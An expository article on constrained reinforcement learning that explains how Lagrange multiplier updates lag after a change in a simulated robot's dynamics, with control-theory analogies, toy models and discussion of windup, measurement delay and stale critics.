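# Lagrange multiplier lag and constraint violations after a change in dynamics

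## Constrained reinforcement learning and the role of the multiplier

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which measures harm or risk, and sets a limit on the agent's total cost. A common way to keep the agent within this limit is to multiply the cost by a weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the result from the reward. During training, the multiplier rises after costs have exceeded the limit and falls after they have stayed below it. If the agent's surroundings suddenly change, the right multiplier usually changes too, and training takes time to find it. During this delay, called the multiplier lag, the agent may break its limit.

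### A robot under a speed limit

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that runs along a straight line, and researchers have long used it to test learning algorithms. At every time step the agent reads 17 numbers describing the robot's posture and motion and sets the torque on six joints. Its reward is the forward speed minus a small penalty for large torques. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, adds a speed limit: the cost is 1 at each time step when the robot exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) sets the limit at 3.2096 metres per second. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) explains that the speed limit in these tasks is half the top speed an agent reaches after a million steps of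 training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost. The robot could therefore easily exceed the limit, and it earns more reward by running faster.

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, in practice a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The return J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns in an average episode, and J_C(π) is the total cost. (Most theoretical papers give later time steps slightly less weight in both sums, but this makes no essential difference here.) For the cheetah, J_C is the expected number of time steps per episode spent above the speed limit. The cost limit d is the largest value of J_C that the designer will accept, while the speed limit is part of the cost function. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on this task with d = 25 and d = 400 in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian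 Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In an episode of 1,000 steps, d = 25 lets the robot speed 2.5% of the time.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. Adding a cost function and a limit makes it a constrained Markov decision process. The agent's problem is then:

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

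The constraint applies to an average, so a single episode may exceed d without violating it. A designer who cannot tolerate even one such episode needs a different formulation.

### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so maximising L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc in place of r, and any standard algorithm can be used. The multiplier sets the size of the penalty for violating the constraint. At λ = 4, each time step above the speed limit reduces the cheetah's reward by 4. If λ is too low, the cheetah still gets more reward by speeding, and if λ is too high, it hardly moves.

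Choosing the penalty weight by hand is hard. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to keep their average motor torque below 25% and tried several fixed weights. With a weight of 0.1, the cheetah used 13.9% torque but earned a return of −0.4, which means it had stopped running. With a weight of 0.00001, it earned 2,462 but used 40.8% torque. The weight of 0.1 was too low for a humanoid robot, which used 28.5% torque. An automatically adjusted weight gave the cheetah a return of 1,547 at 26.7% torque, by far the best compromise of the three, though still slightly over the limit.

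The balancing multiplier λ* is the value of λ at which a policy optimal for the penalised objective also meets the cost limit. To see that such a value exists, let D(λ) be the largest value of L that any policy attains at a given λ. A policy that respects the limit has J_C − d ≤ 0, so the penalty term cannot lower its score, and D(λ) is at least the best return available within the limit. The multiplier λ* minimises this upper bound. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the minimum equals the best permitted return, provided that rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare. The cheetah satisfies the second condition by standing still. The result is not obvious, because return is not a concave function of the policy. They describe each policy by how often it leads the agent to each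 pair of state and action. Return and cost are both linear in those frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a convex set, so the problem becomes a linear program.

At the optimum, λ* is also the rate at which the best achievable return rises as the limit d is relaxed, which economists call a shadow price. *CLAUSE* (2025), a paper on agents that search knowledge graphs under budgets, states this relation for constrained decision processes in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheetah's best available return at an expected cost of c is 1,500 + 40√c. The slope of this curve is 20/√c, which equals 4 at c = 25, so a cost limit of 25 gives λ* = 4. With a penalty of 4 per speeding step, the robot gains by speeding on up to 25 steps and loses by speeding on more.

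The balancing multiplier is zero when the limit does not bind. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) states that the constraint can be removed if even the most expensive policy stays within the budget. Likewise, a speed limit of 3.2 metres per second does not bind for a cheetah too badly damaged to reach that speed.

An agent can have the correct multiplier and still violate its limit, because at λ* *some* optimal policy meets the limit, but others may score equally well on the penalised objective and break it. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a three-state example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two states and as much time as possible in the other. At the balancing multipliers, every policy earns the same penalised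 reward, so knowing λ* does not help find the right one. They expect such ties to be common, since constrained problems often require randomised policies while an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic solution.

### The dual ascent rule

Since nobody knows λ* beforehand, most algorithms start from a guess and correct it with the rule known as dual ascent:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(J_C − d)).

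After each batch of experience, the training program compares the measured cost with the limit and changes λ in proportion to the difference. With a step size K_I = 0.01 and a limit d = 25, a batch in which the cheetah averages 75 speeding steps per episode raises λ by 0.5, and a batch averaging 15 lowers it by 0.1. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward speeding. K_I is called the integral gain because λ adds up past excesses as an integral controller does. PPO-Lag, the most widely used algorithm of this kind, is PPO with this update rule added. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation of the OmniSafe software library, warns that its results depend heavily on the starting value of λ and on the step size, because large values can lower the reward and small ones can leave the agent in violation of the constraint.

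The rule has a justification in the function D. If the policy is the best one for the current λ, the slope of D at that point is d − J_C. A step of dual ascent therefore moves λ downhill on D, towards λ*. (The word "ascent" comes from the mirror-image convention, in which one minimises a loss.)

The argument fails if the policy is not the best one for the current λ. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider the extreme case of a policy that does not respond to λ at all. Its return and cost are constants, so L is a straight line in λ, and its minimum lies at one end of the permitted range, at zero if the cost is below the limit and at the maximum if it is above. The measured cost of a policy that has not yet reacted to λ therefore shows which way to move λ, but not how far.

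### Why convergence proofs move the multiplier slowly

Theorists have dealt with this difficulty by letting the policy settle before the multiplier changes much. Tessler and colleagues assume that the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's shrinks to zero as training goes on. Without this separation, the policy and the multiplier would each have to adapt to the other while it was still changing. The proof has two stages. In the first, they treat λ as a constant and show that the policy settles at a solution for that λ. In the second, they treat the policy as already settled and follow λ as it changes under the rule above.

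Paternain and colleagues analyse an algorithm that separates policy training from multiplier updates. It runs a reinforcement learning method until the policy is nearly optimal for the current λ, takes a single dual ascent step, and repeats. The number of dual ascent steps needed is at most |λ₀ − λ*|² / (2ηε), where λ₀ is the starting value, η the step size and ε the accuracy wanted. Each step includes an entire training run. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that this may take too much computation and that practical algorithms update the policy and λ together, with the policy changing faster. They compared the two approaches on a small grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge. When they solved the policy problem exactly before each multiplier step, the gap to the optimum effectively vanished. With one policy step per multiplier step, the gap shrank more slowly, and they prove only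 that it comes close to zero.

Recent work keeps the assumption in one form or another. Yu and colleagues hold λ fixed through many policy updates in their convergence theorem. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which studies teams of agents that share constraints, assumes that the policy is never more than a fixed amount worse than the best one for the current multipliers. The multiplier can also be slow in experiments. In their robot experiments, Tessler and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for the policy and 0.0000005 for the multiplier. The ratio of 600 to 1 is only a rough guide to their relative speeds, because the two rates act on quantities with different units.

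These proofs concern an environment that stays the same, where a slow multiplier only delays convergence. They set no limit on how long this takes and do not rule out violations along the way. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that a slow multiplier may let many violating policies pass before the penalty takes full effect. A sudden change in the environment makes the problem worse, because step sizes that strictly satisfy the condition of Tessler and colleagues shrink towards zero. The later in training the change comes, the less each update can correct for it.

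### When the dynamics change

A dynamics shift is a change in the environment's transition probabilities while the cost function and the limit stay the same. In their cheetah experiments, Coursey and colleagues remove or restore one of the robot's legs every million time steps, over eight phases, and keep the speed limit at 3.2096 metres per second. After each shift, the same torques produce different movements, so any given policy has a new return and a new cost. The trade-off between return and cost also changes, and λ* changes with it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the penalty weights that reproduce the constrained problem depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

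In the invented example, let the curve 1,500 + 40√c describe a damaged cheetah, and suppose that after repair the best return at cost c is 2,000 + 60√c. Speeding now earns more reward: the slope at c = 25 has risen from 4 to 6, so the new λ* is 6. If λ is still 4, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has an expected cost of 56.25, more than twice the limit. Further training at λ = 4 will not help, because it leads to this same policy. Only a higher λ brings the cost down. Damage can have the opposite effect. A robot that loses a leg and can barely run needs a lower λ, or a λ of zero. The old λ then makes it too cautious, which reduces reward but breaks no limit, so for a robot like this one, repair may well be more dangerous than damage.

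Multiplier lag can cause temporary violations, in which the cost exceeds d for some number of updates after the shift, then returns to the limit as the policy and the multiplier adjust. In other cases the cost stays above d however long the agent trains in the new environment, and a faster multiplier would not help. One possible reason is that no policy can meet the limit under the new dynamics, so no finite λ* exists and dual ascent increases λ indefinitely. This cannot happen to the cheetah, because it can always stand still. Another is that training gets stuck. The guarantee of Tessler and colleagues holds only if every local minimum of the cost lies within the limit. Otherwise, they note, the algorithm may settle on a policy that violates it. A third reason is the ties that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe. In their example the agent never settles on a satisfactory policy, but keeps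 switching between policies that meet the requirements only on average over time.

Persistent violations also occur in environments that do not change. Spoor and colleagues trained ten agents per setting in such environments and averaged the cost over the last 5% of 35 million steps. On a navigation task with a limit of 10, one automatic update rule ended at a cost of 27.5. They also ran agents with a constant multiplier, chosen for each limit after a sweep over 25 values. A constant multiplier cannot lag in an unchanging environment, yet on an object-pushing task these runs ended at an average cost of 28.1 against a limit of 25. The excess by itself proves little, because the runs varied widely (a standard deviation of 5.9) and the best value in the sweep may not be exactly λ*. It does mean that a cost above the limit after a shift is not enough to show that the multiplier caused the violation.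 One also has to know what the same agent's cost would have been without the shift.

### Frozen and learning agents

The multiplier has no direct hold on the robot's legs. Stooke and colleagues write the policy update as

θ ← θ + η∇J(π_θ) − λη∇J_C(π_θ),

where η is the policy's learning rate and ∇ denotes the direction in parameter space in which a quantity grows fastest. This is the only place where λ has any influence on behaviour. The same is true of PPO-Lag as OmniSafe implements it: the program computes the new λ from the latest episode costs and then uses it in the objective for the next policy update. A higher price becomes slower running only after the policy's parameters have moved.

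Many agents stop learning before deployment. If the dynamics shift for a cheetah with a frozen policy, its cost may jump above the limit and stay there, but λ plays no part in this. Further dual ascent steps would not change how the robot runs. This is a robustness failure, and the remedy is a policy that tolerates the change or a return to training. Multiplier lag matters only for agents that keep learning after the shift and for less common designs, such as the one by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, in which the policy takes λ as an input. The agents of Coursey and colleagues train through all eight phases of damage and repair, so the lag can affect them.

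## Why the multiplier lags and how much violation that implies

Dual ascent raises λ only while the measured cost is above the limit, so some violation is unavoidable whenever a change in dynamics raises λ*. The net violation depends only on how far λ has to move and on the step size K_I.

### Dual ascent as integral control

Let x be the excess cost, J_C − d, at a given update. As long as the rule never has to stop λ at zero, N updates give

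λ_N = λ_0 + K_I(x_0 + x_1 + … + x_{N−1}).

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write the classical update in this form. The multiplier is a running total of past errors, scaled by K_I, so the update is an integral controller. A car's cruise control, for example, can add up the gap between the set speed and the actual speed over time and open the throttle in proportion to the total. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, contrast integral control with proportional control, which responds to the present error, and derivative control, which responds to where the error is heading.

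Integral control is popular because it removes lasting errors. If the running total of the error settles at a constant value, the error must be zero, since a nonzero error would keep changing the total. Åström and Murray prove this for any process that has an equilibrium, linear or not. For a safe agent, if training settles with λ above zero, the cost equals the limit.

The lag has the same origin. Because λ is a running total of errors, just after a shift it still reflects costs from the old environment, and the new costs change it one update at a time. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the instability of these algorithms to this delay, even with a single multiplier.

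### Why cost and multiplier oscillate

A running total also tends to overshoot. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if λ is already past λ*, and starts to fall only once the cost drops below the limit. In a regular oscillation, λ therefore peaks as the cost falls through the limit, a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) after the cost peaks. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200, whose cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. They regard it as typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

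The standard analysis is much older than safe reinforcement learning. Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied a neural network that minimises a function f while keeping another function g at zero. In the present setting f is the negative of the return, g is the excess cost, and the network's state is the vector of policy parameters θ. If training proceeds in very small steps, the two updates become differential equations, where a dot marks a rate of change:

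θ̇ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

The constant α, which Stooke and colleagues added, plays the part of K_I. Differentiating the first equation produces a term −λ̇∇g, and replacing λ̇ by αg gives

θ̈ + Aθ̇ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring force, which pulls the parameters back towards the constraint. The damping matrix A supplies the friction and consists of the curvatures of f and g.

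Platt and Barr use the system's energy to show when the motion dies out. With α included, the energy is ½|θ̇|² + ½αg², and its rate of change is −θ̇ᵀAθ̇. If A is positive definite, there is friction in every direction and the energy decreases. Provided the parameters and λ stay bounded, the system comes to rest with the constraint satisfied. The step size K_I appears in the spring term but not in A, so increasing it stiffens the spring without adding friction. Platt and Barr report the same effect when they scale up the constraint. The system begins to oscillate, then oscillates faster and takes longer to converge.

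Damping is not guaranteed. In one of their examples, which decodes a noisy signal, f is linear and the method oscillated without damping until they added a further penalty term. For a neural-network policy, the curvatures of return and cost can have either sign, so A may not provide damping in some directions. Paternain and colleagues use the frequencies of states and actions as coordinates for their proof. Return and cost are both linear in those coordinates, so A would be zero. Practical algorithms do not follow gradients in those coordinates, but this is still a reason not to assume damping.

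### The accounting identity

The running total also answers the question of how much violation a shift causes. Suppose that λ had settled before the shift and that it eventually settles at the new λ*. Subtracting the starting value from both sides and dividing by K_I gives

net violation = (new λ* − old λ) / K_I.

In the invented example of the repaired cheetah, λ* rises from 4 to 6. With K_I = 0.01, the net violation is 200, equivalent to eight updates at twice the limit of 25. This violation is measured in cost per episode, summed over updates, so the number of extra speeding steps depends on how many episodes go into each update. Stooke and colleagues collected 13,312 time steps per update, or about 13 episodes of 1,000 steps. At that rate, a net violation of 200 means about 2,700 speeding steps beyond the allowance.

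The policy's learning speed and the shape of the trade-off between return and cost do not appear in the identity, but they affect how the violation is spread over time. The lag, counted in updates, is the distance λ has to move divided by the product of K_I and the average excess. If the cost stays 20 above the limit, λ needs 10 updates to rise by 2, and if it stays only 2 above, λ needs 100. The total violation is the same in both cases. A mild violation therefore tends to last longer, because each update raises λ by less.

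Control engineers have long known this result. *Controller Design*, a textbook chapter on proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, considers a lasting disturbance at the input of a process, such as a hill that requires a car to use more throttle. If the control signal has to end up one unit higher, the error summed over time equals 1/k_i, where k_i is the integral gain. A shift that raises λ* by one unit corresponds to this disturbance. The result also holds when the controller has proportional and derivative terms, since both vanish once the error has settled at zero. Åström and Murray derive the same relation and use k_i to measure how well a controller rejects disturbances.

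*Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses a closely related method. It adds a quadratic penalty of strength σ to the Lagrangian and also uses σ as the multiplier's step size. The paper shows that the violation is approximately (λ* − λ)/σ near the optimum. One update at that violation therefore raises the multiplier by about λ* − λ, which brings it close to λ*. The total violation still obeys the identity, but the agent incurs it in a single update, and a larger σ makes it smaller.

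The identity holds only if training settles, K_I stays constant, and every step is proportional to the error. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam breaks the last condition because it rescales each step according to the size of recent ones, so the sum of errors no longer determines λ. The identity also applies to measured costs, which differ from the true expected costs by sampling error. Sampling error should largely cancel over many updates but can matter in a short transient.

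### A toy model of the transient

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the path that cost and multiplier take. Let x again be the cost minus the limit, and let l = λ − λ* be the error of the multiplier. At each update they change to

x' = x + ρ(−b·l − x)

l' = l + K_I·x

Here −b·l is the excess cost that a fully adapted policy would have at the current λ, so b measures how strongly cost responds to the multiplier. The policy covers a fraction ρ of the remaining distance at each update. If b = 10, ρ = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, and a shift raises λ* from 1.5 to 3.5, then l starts at −2. In the model, the cost jumps immediately to the level that a fully adapted policy would have at the old λ in the new environment, so x starts at 20.

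The multiplier reaches its new target of 3.5 after about 12 updates. The cost is then still 11 above the limit because the policy has not caught up, so λ keeps rising. The cost falls to the limit after about 23 updates, when λ peaks near 4.17. This overshoot pushes the cost to 3.9 below the limit around update 35, and smaller swings follow. The net violation is 200, as the identity requires. The gross violation, which counts only the updates above the limit, is about 284, and the updates below the limit account for the difference of 84.

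Whether the model oscillates depends on the relative speed of policy and multiplier. Its solutions combine powers zⁿ, where n is the number of updates and z solves

z² − (2 − ρ)z + (1 − ρ + ρbK_I) = 0.

The roots are complex, and the solution oscillates, when K_I·b exceeds ρ/4. In the example K_I·b is 0.1 and ρ/4 is 0.025. To avoid oscillation the multiplier would have to be four times slower, which is in the spirit of the convergence proofs that require a slow multiplier. But by the identity, a multiplier that is four times slower causes four times the net violation. The results for five values of K_I, with everything else unchanged, are:

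| K_I | Net violation | Gross violation | Updates until cost first reaches the limit | Highest λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 800 | 800 | approaches it from above | 3.50 |
| 0.005 | 400 | 432 | 45 | 3.65 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 284 | 23 | 4.17 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 229 | 14 | 5.08 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 283 | 8 | 7.15 |

Net violation keeps falling as K_I rises, but gross violation reaches a minimum and then increases, because a fast multiplier repeatedly sends the cost back above the limit. A design rule in Åström and Murray sets K_I to one divided by twice the product of the process's gain (here b) and its response time (here 1/ρ), which gives 0.005 for this model. The rule is meant to keep overshoot small, and it does so here, but gross violation is nearly twice as high as at 0.02, so a setting that produces a smooth plot of λ may be a poor choice for safety.

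Some details of the model affect the gross figure but not the net one. Suppose the shift leaves the current policy's cost at the limit, and the cost rises only as the agent learns to exploit the new dynamics. With K_I = 0.01, the net violation is still 200, but the gross violation falls to about 249. The update order also matters. In the model, the policy responds to the old λ, whereas PPO-Lag computes the new λ first. With that order, the gross violation is about 265. The difference grows at high gains. At K_I = 0.1, the model as written oscillates forever (ignoring the stop at zero), but the oscillation still dies out if the new λ is computed first. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) recommends this order and cites proofs that it keeps some simple two-player problems bounded where simultaneous updates diverge.

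Experiments only partly match the model. Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over a wide range on a task in which the four-legged robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 50. As K_I increased, the oscillations of the cost became faster, as in the model, but they also became smaller and eventually disappeared. Reward also fell. On a related task, K_I = 0.1 drove the penalty weight from one extreme to the other, which seems to have kept the robot from learning to earn rewards. The experiments probably differ from the model because the model is linear, while the real algorithm restricts how far the policy can move in one update and divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, which limits the effect of a very large λ. Those agents also started from scratch in an unchanging environment. The toy model's best value of K_I should therefore not be taken as a recommendation, although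 a fast response does conflict with steady learning.

### Net or gross?

*Controller Design* draws the same distinction under other names. The integrated error lets positive and negative errors cancel, and the integrated absolute error does not. The two are equal if the error never changes sign. In one of the chapter's examples, a well-damped loop with k_i = 0.25, they are 4.00 and 4.26. In an oscillating loop they can be far apart, and for an oscillation that never dies out the chapter gives an integrated error of zero. (The integrated absolute error also counts errors on the safe side, which gross violation leaves out.)

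According to the chapter, integrated error is a natural choice when a product flows into a mixing tank, because a batch that is too strong makes up for one that is too weak. Similarly, if a safety cost stands for wear on a robot's joints, easy episodes can offset hard ones. Gross violation is the better measure for collisions or injuries, which easy episodes can't offset. Stooke and colleagues use it as their overall measure of safety during training, summing the positive part of the excess across all updates.

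The identity is still useful in such cases because gross violation is never smaller than net violation. If λ has to rise by 2 and K_I is 0.01, dual ascent will produce a gross violation of at least 200 however quickly the policy learns, and oscillation can only add to that.

### When the limit was slack, or λ* falls

If the limit did not bind before the shift, as with the cheetah too damaged to reach the speed limit, the rule that λ cannot fall below zero shortens the lag. Without it, 1,000 updates at 20 below the limit would take λ to −200 with K_I = 0.01, and after repair the agent would have to exceed the limit by a total of 20,000 before any penalty appeared. With the rule, λ stays at zero, and the identity holds from the last update at which λ was zero.

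If repair raises λ* to 6, λ has to rise all the way from zero, and the net violation from that update on is 600, three times the figure for the earlier rise from 4 to 6. λ stays at zero while the damaged robot recovers and its cost climbs towards the limit, and it rises only after a violation. Yu and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a multiplier with a quadratic regularisation term, and note that the penalty can lag behind the policy when cost estimates arrive late.

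A shift that lowers λ* gives a negative net violation because the agent is too cautious at first, but it can still cause real violations. In a reversed run of the toy model, λ* falls from 3.5 to 1.5, and the limit is high enough for the cost to start 20 below it. The cost stays under the limit for about the first 23 updates while λ falls. By then λ is about 0.83, well below the new λ* of 1.5, and the cost rises to 3.9 above the limit before it settles. The net violation is −200 and the gross violation is 84.

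This matters for environments that switch back and forth, like the one in which Coursey and colleagues remove and restore a leg. Over a full cycle λ* returns to its starting value, so if λ settles in each phase and never hits zero, the net violation is zero. In the toy model the gross violation over the same cycle is 284 + 84 = 368. If an evaluation averages cost over many such cycles, the agent could appear to respect its limit exactly.

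### Windup

The identity assumes that λ settles, which it cannot do if no policy meets the limit. For example, a drone might be allowed to spend at most 25 time steps per episode outside a permitted corridor. In a storm, even the most careful policy spends 35 steps outside. The excess never falls below 10, so with K_I = 0.01 every update adds at least 0.1 to λ. If λ was 6 before the storm, it is at least 106 after 1,000 updates. Once the policy is as careful as it can be, raising λ further does not reduce the violation.

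Engineers call this integrator windup. Åström and Murray illustrate it with a car on cruise control that reaches a hill so steep that full throttle is barely enough. The car slows down and the integral of the error grows. The car regains its set speed 25 seconds into the simulation, but the controller's output is still above full throttle, so the car overshoots and returns to the set speed only at about 40 seconds.

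Suppose the wind drops and the drone's λ* returns to 6. The cost of an episode cannot be negative, so the excess cost cannot be lower than −25, and λ can fall by at most 0.25 per update. It therefore takes at least 400 updates to fall from 106 to 6. For most of that time the reward has little weight. In the rescaled objective that Stooke and colleagues use, its weight at λ = 106 is 1/107. The drone loses reward at first, but λ may then fall below its target, as in the reversed toy model, and let the cost exceed the limit.

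λ can also fall slowly in settings without storms. In an episode of 1,000 steps with a limit of 25, the cost can be as much as 975 above the limit but only 25 below it, so λ can rise up to 39 times as fast as it can fall. A short burst of very high cost can therefore leave an agent overcautious for a long time. Sohrabi and colleagues explain more generally that the multiplier depends on the whole history of violations, and that after a long period of them it is large enough to enforce the constraint beyond the required level.

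The simplest protection is a cap on λ. Platt and Barr suggest one for contradictory constraints, such as requiring a variable to be both 0 and 1, which would otherwise send the multipliers to infinity. With a cap of 10, the drone's λ could be back at 6 after 16 updates. However, the cap has to be chosen without knowing λ*. If it is too low, λ cannot reach λ* and the violation becomes permanent. For the repaired cheetah with λ* = 6, a cap of 5 would leave the expected cost at 36, above the limit of 25.

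Åström and Murray's remedy for the car is to feed the difference between the commanded throttle and the throttle the engine can deliver back into the integrator, so that its total stops growing. A learning agent has no known limit equivalent to full throttle. When its cost stays high, it is hard to tell whether no better policy exists or the agent has not found one yet. In the second case, λ may have to keep rising.

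Another option is the dual restart, which resets λ to zero as soon as the constraint is strictly satisfied. Sohrabi and colleagues tested it on an image classifier that had to keep no more than 30% of the connections in each layer. With plain dual ascent, every layer ended 5.2 to 27.8 percentage points below that limit, which reduced accuracy. With restarts, the layers ended 0 to 1.2 points above it. However, an agent's expected cost is harder to compute exactly than a network's density, and Sohrabi and colleagues warn that noise can make a violated constraint look satisfied, or that a constraint may be satisfied only briefly. For a cheetah with λ* = 6, a single batch whose estimated cost happened to fall below the limit would remove the whole penalty, and by the identity, raising λ from 0 back to 6 would require another 600 in net violation.

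## Other delays that look like multiplier lag

After a dynamics shift, the cost can stay above the limit for several reasons besides a slow multiplier. The training program may still be averaging in costs from before the shift, the networks that predict cost may be out of date, and the policy takes time to change. A cost curve alone therefore does not show how much of the violation comes from multiplier lag.

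### One pass of the learning loop

Suppose the cheetah regains its leg just as a new batch begins. The PPO-Lag code in OmniSafe then goes through five steps:

1. Collect episodes. The robot runs with the old policy for the whole batch. In the example in OmniSafe's tutorial, a batch is 20,000 time steps, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps.
2. Estimate the cost. The program averages over recent episodes, some of which may predate the shift (measurement delay).
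3. Update λ from this average (multiplier lag).
4. Update the critics, which are networks that predict future reward and future cost (stale critics).
5. Update the policy with the new λ (policy lag).

Steps 4 and 5 alternate over small portions of the batch. OmniSafe's SAC-Lag, a constrained version of soft actor-critic that reuses old experience, instead updates λ last, so a new λ affects the policy only in the next pass.

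### Measurement delay

Measurement delay is the time between a change in the agent's true cost and when that change shows up in the number used to update λ. Some of this delay is unavoidable with whole-episode costs, because the program has to wait for episodes to end and the batch to fill. A shift early in a batch can cause almost 20,000 steps of violation before λ moves.

Smoothing the cost adds to the delay. PPO-Lag takes its cost from OmniSafe's log, where the code averages it over the last 50 episodes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports a window of 100 episodes, which is five batches of 20. With that window, if the cheetah's cost jumps from 15 to 45 and the limit is 25, the average after the first new batch is 21, so λ falls even though every new episode breaks the limit. The average reaches 45 only after the fifth batch.

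λ also responds late when the agent returns within its limit, because the average still contains earlier violations and λ keeps rising. Each episode eventually has the same total influence on λ as it would without smoothing, so the net violation does not change, but the gross violation does. In the toy model, averaging over five updates raises the gross violation from 284 to about 339 and the highest λ from 4.17 to about 4.46.

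Tetteh and Fleming tried to add an earlier signal of danger to the λ update. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to compare driving-simulator frames with descriptions of imminent crashes. They then added the average score, multiplied by a small weight, to the excess cost in the update. The effect was negligible. In 8,572 updates from 189 runs, the added term never exceeded 0.005, while the median distance between cost and limit was 15.2. When they recalculated the updates without the term, λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run.

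A larger weight would not have solved the problem, because averaging over a batch discards the order of the frames. Tetteh and Fleming point out that even a perfect collision detector would lose its advance warning this way. The scores also gave no advance warning on a racing task, where none of them rose in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision. On the busiest of three road settings, the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the limit fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but the agents there also received a reward bonus based on CLIP, and the change in λ was too small to explain the improvement.

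### Policy lag

Policy lag is the delay between a change in λ or in the environment and the policy's adjustment to it. Some of this delay comes from PPO, which limits policy changes because a large change based on a single batch can ruin a policy. OmniSafe can also stop an update early, once the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones by a set amount. Even if λ jumped to its new value immediately, behaviour would change only by a limited amount per batch.

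*Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu et al., 2024) reports PPO-Lag runs on a simulated car with λ held constant and a cost limit of 10. At λ = 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0003 left the cost above the limit and 0.0006 worked better, but at λ = 5 the lower rate was better. Multiplier lag could not have caused the violation at λ = 1 because λ was fixed, but someone who saw only that run's cost curve might have blamed the multiplier.

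Their theory separates the two sources of error. They bound how far the best λ found in K updates is from optimal, measured by the function D. The bound has three terms:

|λ₀ − λ*|² / (2ζK) + (a term proportional to ζ) + (average policy error).

Here ζ is the multiplier's step size, and the policy error is the amount by which the policy falls short of the best one for the current λ. The first term shrinks as training goes on, and a smaller ζ reduces the second. Neither removes the third, which Chen and colleagues reduce by adapting the policy's learning rate. In one version, this rate is 1/(2(L_R + λL_C)), where L_R and L_C are upper limits on how quickly the gradients of return and cost can change. By this formula, a learning rate that suited the old λ is too high once λ has risen. The derivation assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is generally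 untrue in reinforcement learning.

### Stale critics and replay data

The policy update uses the cost critic to judge whether an action led to more cost than usual. Just after a shift, the critic still predicts costs under the old dynamics. PPO combines these predictions with observed costs. In SafePO, a library similar to OmniSafe, the default weight on observed costs falls by about 6% with each step into the future, so the estimate relies mostly on the critic for costs more than about 17 steps ahead. OmniSafe computes these estimates before it retrains the critic on the new batch, so the first policy update after a shift uses a critic that has not been trained on any data from the new dynamics.

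A change in λ can also make a critic stale. Stooke and colleagues note that earlier methods trained a single critic on reward and penalty combined, so its predictions became wrong as soon as λ changed. They train separate critics for reward and cost, as OmniSafe does, and apply λ only when combining the two.

PPO discards each batch after use, but off-policy algorithms such as SAC keep past experience in a replay buffer and continue to train on it. If the buffer holds the last million time steps, half of its contents still come from the old dynamics 500,000 steps after a shift. In an environment that changes every million steps, as in the experiments of Coursey and colleagues, the buffer would contain some old data after each change until the next one.

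Errors in the cost estimate matter most when the program also uses it to update λ. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* why cost estimates have to be more accurate than reward estimates. A reward critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. But dual ascent compares the cost with a fixed limit, so an estimate on the wrong side of the limit reverses the update. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 28 and the estimate is 23, λ falls when it should rise, which weakens the penalty while the policy is still over the limit.

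Even if such errors average zero at first, they become biased toward underestimation because the policy learns to prefer actions with a low *estimated* cost, and the critic tends to underestimate the cost of those actions. The low estimates then become training targets for other states, which spreads the bias. Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag on two tasks and compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the agent did poorly at keeping to its cost limit.

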